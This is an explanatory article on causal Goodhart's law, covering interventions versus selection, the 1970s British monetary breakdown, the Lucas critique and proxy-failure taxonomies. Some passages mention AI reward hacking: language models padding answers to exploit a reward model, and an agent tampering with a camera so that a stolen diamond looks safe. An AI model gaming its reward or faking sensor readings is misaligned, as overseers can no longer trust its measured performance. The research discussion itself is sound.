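# Causal Goodhart: when acting on a proxy breaks its link to the goal

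## Proxies, goals, and the difference between selecting and intervening

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measurement stops being a good guide to a goal because someone acts on it. People often cannot observe their goal directly, so they watch a proxy, such as an exam mark for learning or a blood test for health. The proxy may track the goal closely for years while people only observe it, then stop tracking it once someone tries to raise it. The name comes from Charles Goodhart, a British economist who described a similar breakdown in monetary policy in 1975. The word "causal" limits the term to cases where the action itself breaks the link, by changing or bypassing the causes that connected the proxy to the goal.

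A barometer is about the simplest case. When air pressure over a region drops far enough, the mercury falls, and a storm arrives shortly afterwards. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the example in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* retells it as a case of one cause with two regular effects. A captain can avoid many storms by staying in port whenever the reading is low, but pushing the needle of a dial barometer to "fair" does not stop the storm.

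The goal, G, is the quantity someone wants to raise, which for the two captains is good weather at sea. The proxy, or metric, M, is the measured quantity they use in its place. The regulator is the person or machine that acts on the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives each possible state of the world s a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). The regulator does not know enough to act on G(s), so it has to use M(s). In the basic version, it keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c, a threshold it sets. Optimisation pressure is how hard the regulator pushes the proxy, and raising c is one way to increase it.

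The first captain is selecting, which means choosing among cases by their proxy value without changing how the cases arise. The second is intervening, which means setting a variable from outside.

### Causal graphs and do(X = x)

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. In the barometer's graph, one arrow runs from air pressure to the reading and another runs from air pressure to the weather. No arrow joins the reading to the weather, though the two move together.

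Behind each graph stands a set of equations, one for each variable that has causes in the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates them with a gas grill:

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas on high (3), the igniter pressed (1) and the meat on the grill (1), the flame is high (3) and the meat comes out well done (3). If somebody then sets the flame to low (1) by some means that ignores the gas and the igniter, we find the result by replacing the flame's equation with Flame = 1 and leaving every other equation unchanged. The meat comes out rare (1), but the gas stays at 3, because intervening on the flame changes its effects and not its causes. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the flame.

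An intervention that sets X to x is usually written do(X = x), as in do(Flame = 1). It doesn't have to be a human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as any causal process that comes suitably from outside the system, so a knock from a falling book counts as much as a captain's finger.

For the barometer, do(M = "fair") deletes the arrow from air pressure to the reading. The needle's position now reflects the choice of whoever moved it, so it no longer carries information about the pressure or, through the pressure, about the weather.

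### Two slopes

Ordinary statistics deals with conditional quantities such as P(G | M = m), the probability of G given that M equals m. We find it by taking the recorded cases where M happened to equal m and looking at G among them. P(G | do(M = m)) is the probability of G when something has set M to m. The two are easy to confuse because they are written with the same letters.

Two slopes put numbers on the gap. The observational slope is how much G differs, on average, between cases whose M happens to differ by one unit. The interventional slope is how much G changes, on average, when M is set one unit higher. With E for the average:

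Observational slope = E[G | M = m + 1] − E[G | M = m]

Interventional slope = E[G | do(M = m + 1)] − E[G | do(M = m)]

If the relation is a straight line, the observational slope equals Cov(G, M) / Var(M), the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the proxy. A simple regression of G on M estimates this slope.

Some invented figures for the barometer show how much the slopes can differ. Air pressure, A, is measured in hectopascals above or below its average and has a standard deviation of 10. The barometer's random error, e, has a standard deviation of 5. The goal is tomorrow's hours of sunshine, which depend on A and on other influences, u, that average zero. A, e and u are independent of one another.

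M = A + e

G = 5 + 0.2A + u

The observational slope is 0.2 × 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.16 hours per hectopascal, so someone who waits for a reading 10 hectopascals above average can expect 5 + 1.6 = 6.6 hours of sun. The interventional slope is zero, because M does not appear in the equation for G. Someone who picks a day at random and turns the needle to 10 above average can therefore expect 5 hours, the same as with the needle in any other position.

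More data would not help the second planner. Another ten thousand days would make the 0.16 estimate more precise, but it would still be the right number only for choosing a day.

The slope in observed data matches the slope under intervention in some settings, such as a randomised drug trial. Something like a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, don't do so in the trial. Comparing the two groups then estimates the drug's effect, because the observed cases are already cases of intervention. Without randomisation or a good substitute, the two slopes can differ in size and even in sign.

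Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of AI, bases his account of causal failure on this contrast in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). He observes that causal failure disappears when the regulator only samples a case with a high proxy value and does nothing to produce that value. His example is choosing between algorithms by their results on some test inputs. The choice has no effect on how well the chosen algorithm performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise, though other failures can still occur. This holds only while the choice does not affect the cases. A university that admits students by exam mark is selecting in the first year, but once schools respond by drilling students for the exam, its choices are changing how the marks are produced.

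### Goodhart's sentence and British money

The original remark came out of an episode in which a central bank changed policy because it trusted a stable statistical relation. The relation was the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms want to hold, given their incomes, prices and interest rates. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank of England asked him to estimate it for Britain, and that the results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relation. Direct controls had restricted lending by the main British banks more or less continuously since 1939. The Bank wanted to remove them, and the new estimates supported its case. If money holdings fell predictably when interest rates rose, the Bank could manage the money stock through interest rates alone. The Treasury worried about an explosion of credit but eventually agreed, and the controls ended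 in 1971.

Goodhart's equation broke down within a couple of years. In the Bank's own study of the failure, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them it missed by more than twice its standard error. Broad money grew by about 75 per cent over that period. Narrow money, which excludes interest-bearing time deposits, grew by about 20 per cent, and its equation missed by more than twice its standard error in only two quarters.

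Hacche put most of the blame on the reform, which had ended the big banks' agreement on interest rates. The banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, a tradable form of time deposit. This made broad money more attractive to hold than it had been at the same incomes and the same interest rates on other assets. Certificates held outside the banks rose from roughly £420 million to £1,470 million in fifteen months. At times a firm could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money back into the banking system.

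Critics argued instead that lax policy had put too much money into the economy. Hacche replied that the excess should then have appeared in narrow money, and in individuals' holdings during 1972, but it had not. That seems a strong reply, though his own account was also incomplete. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit helped explain the growth of broad money, but the other coefficients still shifted. Most likely, the old relation held under lending limits and an interest-rate cartel, and the Bank used it to justify a reform that abolished both.

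Goodhart stated the general lesson in a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He had noticed that such equations had performed badly in most developed countries, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. *Lifetime achievement*, Central Banking's profile of him, quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He later called this a jocular footnote. The remark was not about official British targets for money growth, because the government began publishing those only in 1976 (Hotson, 2010, *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*).

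### The Lucas critique

Goodhart did not give a mechanism for his observation. The American economist Robert Lucas supplied one in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. He criticized the use of large forecasting models to compare policies. Wages and prices rise faster in booms than in slumps, and economists had built this pattern into their models as a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Some then used the trade-off to argue for sustained inflation.

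Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, writes the standard model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x the variables that include the government's policy, ε random shocks, and θ a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, an economist runs the model on two paths of x and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if F and θ stay the same whichever path the government picks. But F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on their expectations. A change of policy gives them reason to expect something different, so their decisions change, and θ changes too.

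Household spending is his easiest case. On Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a fraction k of their permanent income, meaning roughly what they expect to earn over the long run. This year's income is permanent income plus a temporary part, v. A regression of spending on this year's income therefore finds a slope of

k × Var(permanent income) / (Var(permanent income) + Var(v))

If k = 0.9 and the variance is 4 for permanent income and 1 for the temporary part, v, the slope is 0.72. A finance minister who reads this as "people spend 72 pence of each extra pound" might send every household a one-off £100 and expect £72 of spending. Households that know the payment will not recur will spend very little of it, because it barely raises their permanent income. Suppose the government then starts using temporary payments and levies routinely, and the variance of v rises to 4. New data will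 show a slope of 0.45, although 0.72 was accurate under the old policy.

Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record but denied that it had any bearing on policy advice. He wrote that simulations with them could "in principle, provide no useful information" for that purpose. He also expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. This makes the problem harder to spot, because an outdated relation can keep forecasting tolerably for some time after the policy has changed.

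The Lucas critique is an early statement of the causal form of Goodhart's law, though its mechanism differs from the barometer's. Turning the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather because the needle never influenced it. In Lucas's economy, income does affect spending, but people adapt to the policy, which changes how strong the effect is. In both cases, the mistake is to estimate a relation while a variable arises in one way and rely on it after someone has made the variable arise in another. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted text in his own voice, Goodhart writes that his sentence stating the law contains the core of the Lucas critique, but that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

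### Four kinds of failure

"Goodhart's law" has since become a label for almost any disappointment with a metric. Garrabrant's taxonomy sorts these into four kinds, and his examples all use height and basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant's choice for the best player stood only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.
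- Extremal Goodhart: the relation between proxy and goal fails at values of the proxy far from those observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: the regulator's own intervention changes the proxy's relation to the goal. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball. (Height is the goal here and skill the proxy, the reverse of the other examples.)
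- Adversarial Goodhart: other agents with their own goals exploit or distort the proxy. Players hoping for a professional career lie about their height.

The sunshine figures already contain a regressional failure. On days when the barometer reads 10 above average, the pressure is on average only 8 above, because part of a high reading is instrument error. The wedding planner who picks such a day can expect less sun than if the reading were exact, but more than on a day picked at random. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, whereas causal failures need an intervention. Their definition of causal failure is broader than Garrabrant's original, so the two cover slightly different cases.

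Real episodes often mix the kinds. On Hacche's evidence, the British case looks at least as much causal as adversarial, although Garrabrant considers the adversarial kind the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The banks of 1972 were pursuing their own profits, but they were competing for deposits, as the reform intended, and were not trying to distort the money statistics.

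## What causal Goodhart means, and its three standard forms

In Garrabrant's 2017 definition, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Either the goal causes the proxy, or a third factor causes both. If someone raises the proxy without changing the goal or the third factor, the goal stays where it was. This applies the warning that correlation is not causation to metrics. Garrabrant thought people mostly avoid the error. His examples, such as eating caviar to become rich, sounded obnoxious to him, and he could not think of a good one from AI.

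A few months later, Garrabrant and Manheim published a different definition, in which the regulator intervenes to raise the metric, the intervention changes the causal pathway, and the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The earlier relation between proxy and goal may or may not have been causal. The regulator may have understood it perfectly, because they say this kind of failure "does not require any uncertainty". For example, a planner with an accurate map of wind speeds can build so many windmills that they change the wind and make the map inaccurate.

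Turning the barometer's needle is causal Goodhart under both definitions. Lucas's households fit only the 2018 definition, because the policy changed the link between their income and spending. The 2017 definition does not apply to them because that link was causal.

Later writers have not distinguished the two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2018), which announced the joint paper, still uses the 2017 wording. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) does too, describing causal Goodhart as a non-causal relationship between proxy and goal even though it cites the joint paper. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) follows the newer scheme. It examines a learning program whose past actions affect the variable it learns from, and classifies this problem under one of the 2018 sub-types.

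### Does the regulator have to be mistaken?

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post that followed the paper, Manheim (2018) describes two ways a regulator can get causes wrong and classifies only one of them as causal Goodhart.

Some errors about causes are not causal Goodhart. Suppose a regulator believes that M causes G, when in fact X causes both. If the regulator only selects cases with high M, this still works, because high M tends to mean high X, which tends to mean high G. It fails only if the available cases all have the same X, since M and G are then unrelated. Manheim and Garrabrant liken that to an extremal failure. A regulator might instead overlook a noisy step between the goal and the proxy. The proxy is then less accurate than the regulator thinks, which makes the regressional failure worse.

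Causal Goodhart occurs only when the action changes the causal structure. In Manheim's example, someone removes an animal that eats crops without accounting for the fact that it also eats pests. He finds this failure more worrying than the others because general caution does less to prevent it.

The same post calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding", which contradicts the paper unless the two statements concern different things. A proxy can stop tracking the goal without anyone being wrong. For example, a teacher who changes every mark to an A knows that the marks no longer measure learning. But a bad decision requires a mistake, because someone has to keep trusting the marks or expect the change to produce learning.

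A reader of the post was still unsure what true causal Goodhart was. In one example from Manheim's reply, someone asks an AI system for a cup of H2O. Because water has an ordinary and a heavy form, the system supplies equal amounts of both, causing harm that nobody notices for months. The example doesn't clarify much, because the request left out a distinction that mattered, but no relation between a proxy and a goal broke down.

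### Can an action change a causal graph?

Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, objects that, strictly speaking, intervening on the variables in a causal graph cannot change the graph. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged, as with the flame of the grill. If another part of the graph seems to change, the graph must have left something out. In Lucas's case, if the graph includes only income and spending, the government's one-off payments seem to change the link between them. If the graph also includes what households expect to earn, it shows the payments changing those expectations while the remaining equations hold.

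Mateusz therefore treats every Goodhart failure as an error about the causal graph, and sorts the errors by what the regulator has wrong and how it came to be wrong. The regulator can have the wrong arrows, the wrong equations or the wrong distributions for the random terms. It may have learned these things wrongly from the start, learned them correctly before the world changed, or learned them correctly and then made them wrong by acting. Garrabrant's 2017 definition corresponds to having the wrong arrows, and the 2018 definition to having a correct model that the regulator's action made wrong.

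The scheme handles regressional Goodhart less well. Mateusz says it occurs when an intervention changes the measurement by a route that bypasses the goal. But regressional Goodhart can occur without an intervention, and this definition is close to what other writers call causal Goodhart.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024), a project for a Stanford course on AI alignment, splits the causal category in two. Fronsdal calls a change in the relation between proxy and goal "tampering" if the acting agent causes it and "generalization" if it comes from outside. For example, an agent that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze has a generalization problem if it then encounters a maze with the cheese somewhere else, because the agent did not move the cheese.

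Fronsdal also gives a formal condition for tampering. Take any variable v that the agent can influence. Write s(M) = 1 if raising v raises the proxy, −1 if it lowers the proxy and 0 if it does neither, and define s(G) in the same way for the goal. Tampering is possible if

s(M) × s(G) ≤ 0

(In Fronsdal's version, v can have many dimensions, and cosines of angles replace the signs.) The condition is easy to satisfy, since almost every metric has some cause that doesn't affect the goal. But it excludes a case that Manheim and Garrabrant include, in which the regulator acts on something that raises both quantities, so the product is 1. Fronsdal also stresses that tampering, unlike extremal failure, can happen without extreme proxy values.

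The broad 2018 definition is the most useful of these, and "causal Goodhart" has that meaning from here on. Under this definition, the intervention changes the average of the goal among cases with a given proxy value, E[G | M = m]. This avoids the dispute over whether the graph has changed, because the average can change while every other equation stays the same. The average can also change when the correlation doesn't. If someone shifts a barometer's scale so that every reading comes out 10 too high, the readings correlate with the weather exactly as before, but a day that reads 10 above the old average now brings 5 hours of sun on average instead of 6.6.

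The 2017 definition is too narrow because it omits proxies that caused the goal until someone acted on them, as in Lucas's economy. A definition based on mistakes would depend on what the regulator believed. The definition shouldn't require irreversible damage either, because a barometer whose scale has been moved works again once the scale is put back. A drawback of the broad definition is that it includes some actions that end up helping the goal.

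### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms by whether the regulator acts on a cause that the proxy and the goal share, on an intermediary between them, or on the proxy itself. The table gives an example of each with invented figures. In each row, the first cause (X in the top row, G in the other two) and every e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. All the averages are zero before the regulator acts.

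| Form | Equations before the action | Correlation of M and G | Average G where M = 3 | Action | Average M afterwards | Average G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | M = X + e₁, G = X + e₂ | 0.50 | 1.5 | do(X = 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Intermediary | X = G + e₁, M = X + e₂ | 0.58 | 1.0 | do(X = 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Direct manipulation | M = G + e₁ | 0.71 | 1.5 | do(M = 3) | 3 | 0 |

**Shared cause.** Before the action, the covariance of M and G is the variance of X, which is 1. M and G each have a variance of 2, so their correlation is 1/2. Once X equals 3 in every case, M = 3 + e₁ and G = 3 + e₂. Only the two random terms still vary, and they are independent, so the correlation is 0.

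The observational slope was 0.5, so a rise of 3 in the average proxy would have suggested a rise of 1.5 in the goal, but the goal rose by 3. However, the regulator can no longer use M for later choices. Before the action, a case whose M was 2 above average had, on average, a G that was 1 above average, but afterwards M no longer predicts G.

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills in students who sit two correlated tests. They expect the scores to correlate less afterwards. That depends on how the training changes the differences between students:

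- If it adds 3 to everyone's X, the differences stay the same and so does the correlation, at 0.5.
- If it mostly helps the weakest, and cuts the variance of X from 1 to 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2.
- If a random half of the students get the training, and it adds 3 to their X, the variance of X rises to 3.25 and the correlation rises to 3.25 / 4.25 = 0.76.

So the correlation drops to zero in the table because X is set to the same value for everyone, which few real interventions do. Even when the correlation remains, the average value of the goal at a given proxy value can change. When everyone gains 3, students with an M of 3 have an average G of 3, up from 1.5.

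**Intermediary.** The goal G causes X, and X causes the proxy M. The covariance of G and M is 1, the variance of M is 3, and the correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. Setting X to 3 raises the average proxy to 3 but doesn't change the goal, because do(X = 3) cuts the arrow from G to X. Using the observational slope of 1/3, we would wrongly predict that the goal rises by 1. In Fronsdal's example, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a safe. The diamond determines what the camera records, and the recording is the proxy for the diamond's safety. An agent that controls the camera can make the recording look right even if the diamond is gone.

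Fronsdal notes that the chain can also run from the proxy (M) through the intermediary (X) to the goal (G). With X = M + e₁ and G = X + e₂, setting X to 3 raises the average goal to 3 and leaves the average proxy at 0. The regulator has succeeded, but a progress report based on M would show no change.

In **direct manipulation**, the regulator sets only the proxy, M. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it doesn't matter how the goal and the proxy were connected before. Turning the barometer's needle is an example of this form, even though the barometer's graph contains a shared cause, because the forms depend on where the regulator acts, not on the shape of the graph. After do(M = 3), every case has the same proxy value, so the correlation between proxy and goal is undefined.

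Partial manipulation does nearly as much damage. Suppose a school has 1,000 students with marks M = G + e₁, where G is what they have learned. About 17 of them score 3 or more, and their average G is about 1.75. Somebody then changes the marks of a random 500 students to 3. The correlation between marks and learning across the school falls from 0.71 to 0.28, so marks are still somewhat informative overall. But a university that admits everyone with a mark of 3 or more now gets about 8 students who earned the mark and 500 whose marks were changed. Their average G is 0.03, barely above the average for the whole school.

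The average goal rises in the first form and stays the same in the other two. Manheim and Garrabrant write that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones, and that going further can be counterproductive, but these equations don't produce that result. With a shared cause, a larger X always means a larger average G. Harm requires something these equations leave out. Someone may use the ruined proxy to make a later decision, as the university does, or the action may use up money and time. The action may also lower the goal through an omitted path, a causal route from the action to the goal that the regulator's model leaves out.

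### Garrabrant's test on hard cases

Garrabrant observes that causal failure disappears when the regulator only samples, which gives a way to test for it. In all three rows of the table, untouched cases with M = 3 have an above-average G, so the action caused the failure wherever it left G at zero.

Suppose a basketball coach notices that tall players win games and puts the team in high heels. Height does help in basketball, so read literally, the 2017 definition doesn't count this as a causal failure. By the test, it is one, which seems right because recruiting tall players would improve the team and heels don't. The confusion comes from using "height" for two variables. The length of a player's body affects both how well he plays and the distance from the floor to the top of his head. Heels change that distance without changing the length of his body, so this is direct manipulation. They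 also slow the players down, and that omitted path is why the team gets worse instead of staying the same.

Garrabrant's own doubtful case is a person who avoids the doctor because hearing no bad news usually goes with being healthy. We can write the diagnosis the way we wrote the grill:

Diagnosis = Illness × Visit

People with no diagnosis are, as a group, healthier than average, even if some of them never saw a doctor. But someone who stays at home (Visit = 0) gets a clean record whatever their health. The failure disappears if we only sample people who have no diagnosis, so it is causal. Garrabrant was unsure whether this describes what such people are doing. The doubt is reasonable, because someone who stays away to avoid worrying may have peace of mind as the goal, and a missing diagnosis serves that goal quite well.

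Altering grades is direct manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, an assumption Manheim and Garrabrant state in a footnote. Students who earned high marks have learned more than average, but students whose marks the teacher raised have not. If a school board pays teachers by their students' marks, the board is the regulator and the teacher is an agent with their own goals, so the case is adversarial. The teacher does the same thing to the marks in both cases, so applying the test requires knowing who the regulator is.

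The three definitions differ most on the teacher who trains test-taking. If the goal is a good result on a second test that rewards the same skills, the training raises both scores, so it is not a failure under Garrabrant's original definition or tampering under Fronsdal's condition. The broad definition still applies if the first score has become a worse guide to the second. If the goal is knowledge of the subject, test-taking skill raises the mark without improving that knowledge, and the training is a causal failure under all three definitions. The label for the same lessons and marks therefore depends on the teacher's goal.

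Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the term in a way that does not fit the test. They study language models optimised against a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They treat causal Goodhart as a more general version of regressional Goodhart, using answer length as their example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers with high scores then gives longer answers that are no better.

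Selection alone should not have that result as long as informativeness explains most of the differences in length. The longest of ten answers will then usually be more informative than a random one, though some of its length will be padding, which is a regressional loss. Length stops indicating quality altogether when something other than informativeness produces it, as when training teaches the model to pad. Gao and colleagues use both selection and intervention. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is selection. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model itself, which is an intervention on how answers arise. Only reinforcement learning can produce causal Goodhart in the sense used here.

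Some formal treatments exclude causal Goodhart by construction. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation as keeping only the cases where M is above a threshold m, and then raising m. In its "strong" outcome, the goal's average falls to its lowest possible value. This cannot be causal Goodhart, because the model only selects cases and never changes M in any of them. A theorem about such a model therefore does not cover a regulator who sets M.

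The test also helps with an explanation of broken correlations that does not mention causal structure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers a goal that depends on several features of the world, such as happiness and beauty, and a proxy that counts only some of them. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest level. Neth suggests this is why correlations disappear under optimisation.

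In his worked example, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below zero. Starting from x = y = 3, where the goal is 6, maximising x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where the goal is about 4.25. This failure is extremal by Garrabrant's test, although it looks causal because someone is acting. A regulator who only sampled feasible states and kept the one with the highest x would reach the same state, so the resource limit causes the loss whether or not the regulator intervenes. The example closely resembles Garrabrant's own illustration of extremal Goodhart, in which two correlated quantities have to stay inside a circle.

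### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that his categories are not all of the same type. The regressional and extremal categories, and perhaps the causal one, have statistical definitions, while the adversarial category is defined by agents and what they want. Because the definitions use different terms, it is very hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that together they cover everything. The critic later softened this objection after deciding that Goodhart's law may be too varied for any single formalism.

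The critic still had a second complaint, that regressional Goodhart is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Under the law, a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, but a noisy proxy was imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. A result from Gao and colleagues supports this. If the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected goal rises steadily with the proxy however strong the selection, as the expected sunshine did with the barometer reading.

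That seems right about the name, but the regressional kind is still worth keeping as a baseline. In the bottom row of the table, a regulator who takes the proxy at face value hopes for a G of 3. Selecting cases with M = 3 yields 1.5, and setting M to 3 yields 0. Noise accounts for 1.5 of the shortfall, and the intervention accounts for the other 1.5. Without the baseline, a regulator might blame the intervention for all of it.

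Manheim replied to the critic in the comments, agreeing that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is ultimately one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That largely concedes the original objection, because if adversarial failures work through the other three kinds, they are not a fourth mechanism.

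Fronsdal reaches the same view and reorganizes the scheme around it. The regressional, extremal, tampering and generalization categories describe mechanisms. Each can be "naive", when an agent honestly pursues a flawed proxy, or "adversarial", when an agent exploits the flaw for its own purpose.

The story behind the "cobra effect" shows why the change is an improvement. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the reward as changing what the agent wants:

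Agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had not considered, in this case breeding, and increases it. They classify the story as adversarial Goodhart but also call it a form of causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. Garrabrant's test supports the causal label. If the officials had only counted dead cobras to see where snakes were common, nobody would have had a reason to breed them. The reward was the regulator's intervention, and it changed what a dead cobra indicated by leading people to breed cobras. The story can carry both labels because "causal" describes how the count lost its meaning, while "adversarial" describes the breeders' motive.

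Fronsdal admits that we may not always be able to tell honest pursuit of a bad proxy from deliberate exploitation. This matters little for the causal part of the diagnosis, because the count of dead cobras becomes useless whether the breeders meant to cheat the officials or thought they were supplying what the officials had asked for.

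## When a small push is enough to do harm

In the usual account of a failing proxy, the goal improves for a while and then gets worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that exploit flaws in their training scores, outputs with high proxy scores are better at first, and the link between score and quality breaks down only after training has moved the system towards unfamiliar outputs. If every failure took this course, pushing gently and stopping in time would be enough to avoid harm.

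Some causal failures start with the first push. To say exactly when, let H(d) be the average change in the goal when the regulator raises the proxy by d:

H(d) = E[G | do(raise M by d)] − E[G]

A small push does harm if H slopes downward at d = 0, so that even the first unit lowers the goal. It can also do harm if it takes the system over a threshold it can't cross back over.

### A proxy that predicts gains and causes losses

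Suppose a company owns many shops. For each shop, U is the number of customers who live nearby, M is the number of staff and G is the profit, all measured from the average in convenient units. U and a random term e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

M = U + e

G = 2U − M/2

Shops in busy places employ more people. Each unit of nearby custom brings in 2 units of profit, and each extra employee costs half a unit in wages. (The equations describe shops that already have enough staff. A shop with nobody at the till would lose money.)

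The observational slope is +0.5, because the covariance of G and M is 2 × 1 − 2/2 = 1 and the variance of M is 2. The interventional slope is −0.5, because hiring someone adds a wage but brings no new customers to the neighbourhood.

An investor who buys a shop with M = 2 can expect U to be 1 and profit to be 2 − 1 = 1 above average. A manager who takes an average shop and hires until M = 2 can expect profit to be 1 below average. Hiring less reduces the loss, but any hiring lowers expected profit. Even raising M by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05.

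Many other figures give the same result. If custom is worth a and an employee costs b, so that G = aU − bM, the observational slope is a/2 − b and the interventional slope is −b. So whenever b lies between 0 and a/2, the proxy correlates positively with the goal, but raising the proxy lowers the goal.

Checking the correlation afterwards would not reveal the problem. If the manager adds one employee to every shop, staff and profit still correlate at 0.45, and the slope between them is still +0.5. But the average profit at a given staff level falls. For shops with M = 2, it drops from 1 above the old overall average to equal to it.

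Now compare an extremal failure, in which the proxy is the only cause of the goal:

G = M − M²/10

The first unit of M adds 0.9 to the goal. The goal peaks at 2.5 when M = 5, returns to zero at M = 10 and goes negative after that. Someone who had only seen values of M between 0 and 1 would expect the goal to be about 9 at M = 10. Stopping at 5 gives the largest benefit, and stopping anywhere before 10 is better than never starting, whereas the shop manager does best by not hiring anyone.

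A causal failure can also have a safe dose, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the windmill planner. Suppose each of n windmills produces 10 − n/2 units of power, because every new one slows the wind for the rest. The total is 10n − n²/2. The first windmill adds 9.5, the total peaks at 50 with ten windmills, and twenty produce nothing. Building windmills changes the relation between the mapped wind and the power, but a planner who builds three does well. This fits their remark that extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones. Calling the failure causal describes how the relation breaks, but we still need H to know at what dose the harm begins.

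### Thresholds

A bank keeps some of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest. Its yearly profit is a proxy for its long-run value. At first, lending out a little more of the cash raises both. But below some level of cash, depositors doubt that the bank can pay them, and they all try to withdraw at once. The bank closes, and restoring its cash a week later doesn't reopen it.

If the bank knows the fatal level, it can stop short of it. Suppose it doesn't. Each percentage point of cash it lends out adds £1 million to its value, a run costs £50 million, and the fatal level is equally likely to be anywhere in the next ten points. The expected result of the first one-point cut is

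0.9 × £1 million − 0.1 × £50 million = −£4.1 million

Nine times out of ten, though, the first cut goes well. The next cut is then riskier, because the fatal level lies somewhere in the remaining nine points and the chance of hitting it has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9. The bank may instead take the first success as evidence that cuts are safe. Averaged over what the bank doesn't know, H is negative from the first cut.

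Extremal Goodhart can also have thresholds. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of one extremal failure, a change of regime, G = M + x up to some value of M and G = M + y beyond it. The bank's failure is extremal if banks that have always held so little cash fail just as often. It is causal if depositors panic because they see the bank cutting its cash, and would not have panicked if it had always held that amount.

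### The nail factory

In the essay *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth looked for a simple model in which optimising an almost-right proxy is worse than doing nothing. He found this surprisingly hard, because if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, pushing the proxy harder still tends to improve the goal. So he turned to causal graphs, and to an old story about Soviet factory managers who had to meet a target for the number of nails and made vast numbers of tiny, useless ones.

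In his graph, the economic value of the nails depends on their number, size and strength. The number of machines affects value only by changing the number of nails. The shape of the mould affects both their number and size. A manager can therefore safely use the nail count to decide how many machines to run, but using it to choose a mould would favour a smaller one, which makes more nails but worse ones.

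Wentworth generalises this. If every path from the inputs to the goal runs through the proxy, the proxy is a bottleneck and safe to optimise. If other paths bypass it, raising the proxy can damage whatever lies on them.

The rule needs two more conditions. First, the goal has to keep rising with the proxy. If G = M − M²/10, the proxy M is a perfect bottleneck, but pushing it past 5 lowers the goal G. Second, the regulator has to change the real quantity, because writing a higher number in the ledger doesn't produce more nails.

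When a push affects the goal through parallel paths, whether the first unit helps or harms depends on which path is stronger. For example, a slightly smaller mould might produce 10 more nails an hour, each worth 1, but take 1 millimetre off every nail.

- If a millimetre of length is worth 4, the change brings 10 − 4 = +6.
- If a millimetre is worth 15, it brings 10 − 15 = −5, and the very first shaving of the mould does harm.

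A manager whose model omits the path from mould to size would predict +10 in both cases.

### Pareto frontiers

Wentworth points out that the omitted path probably wouldn't be the stronger one in a factory with randomly chosen settings. A random mould is as likely to be too big as too small, and if it makes giant useless nails, shrinking it produces more nails and makes them a more useful size.

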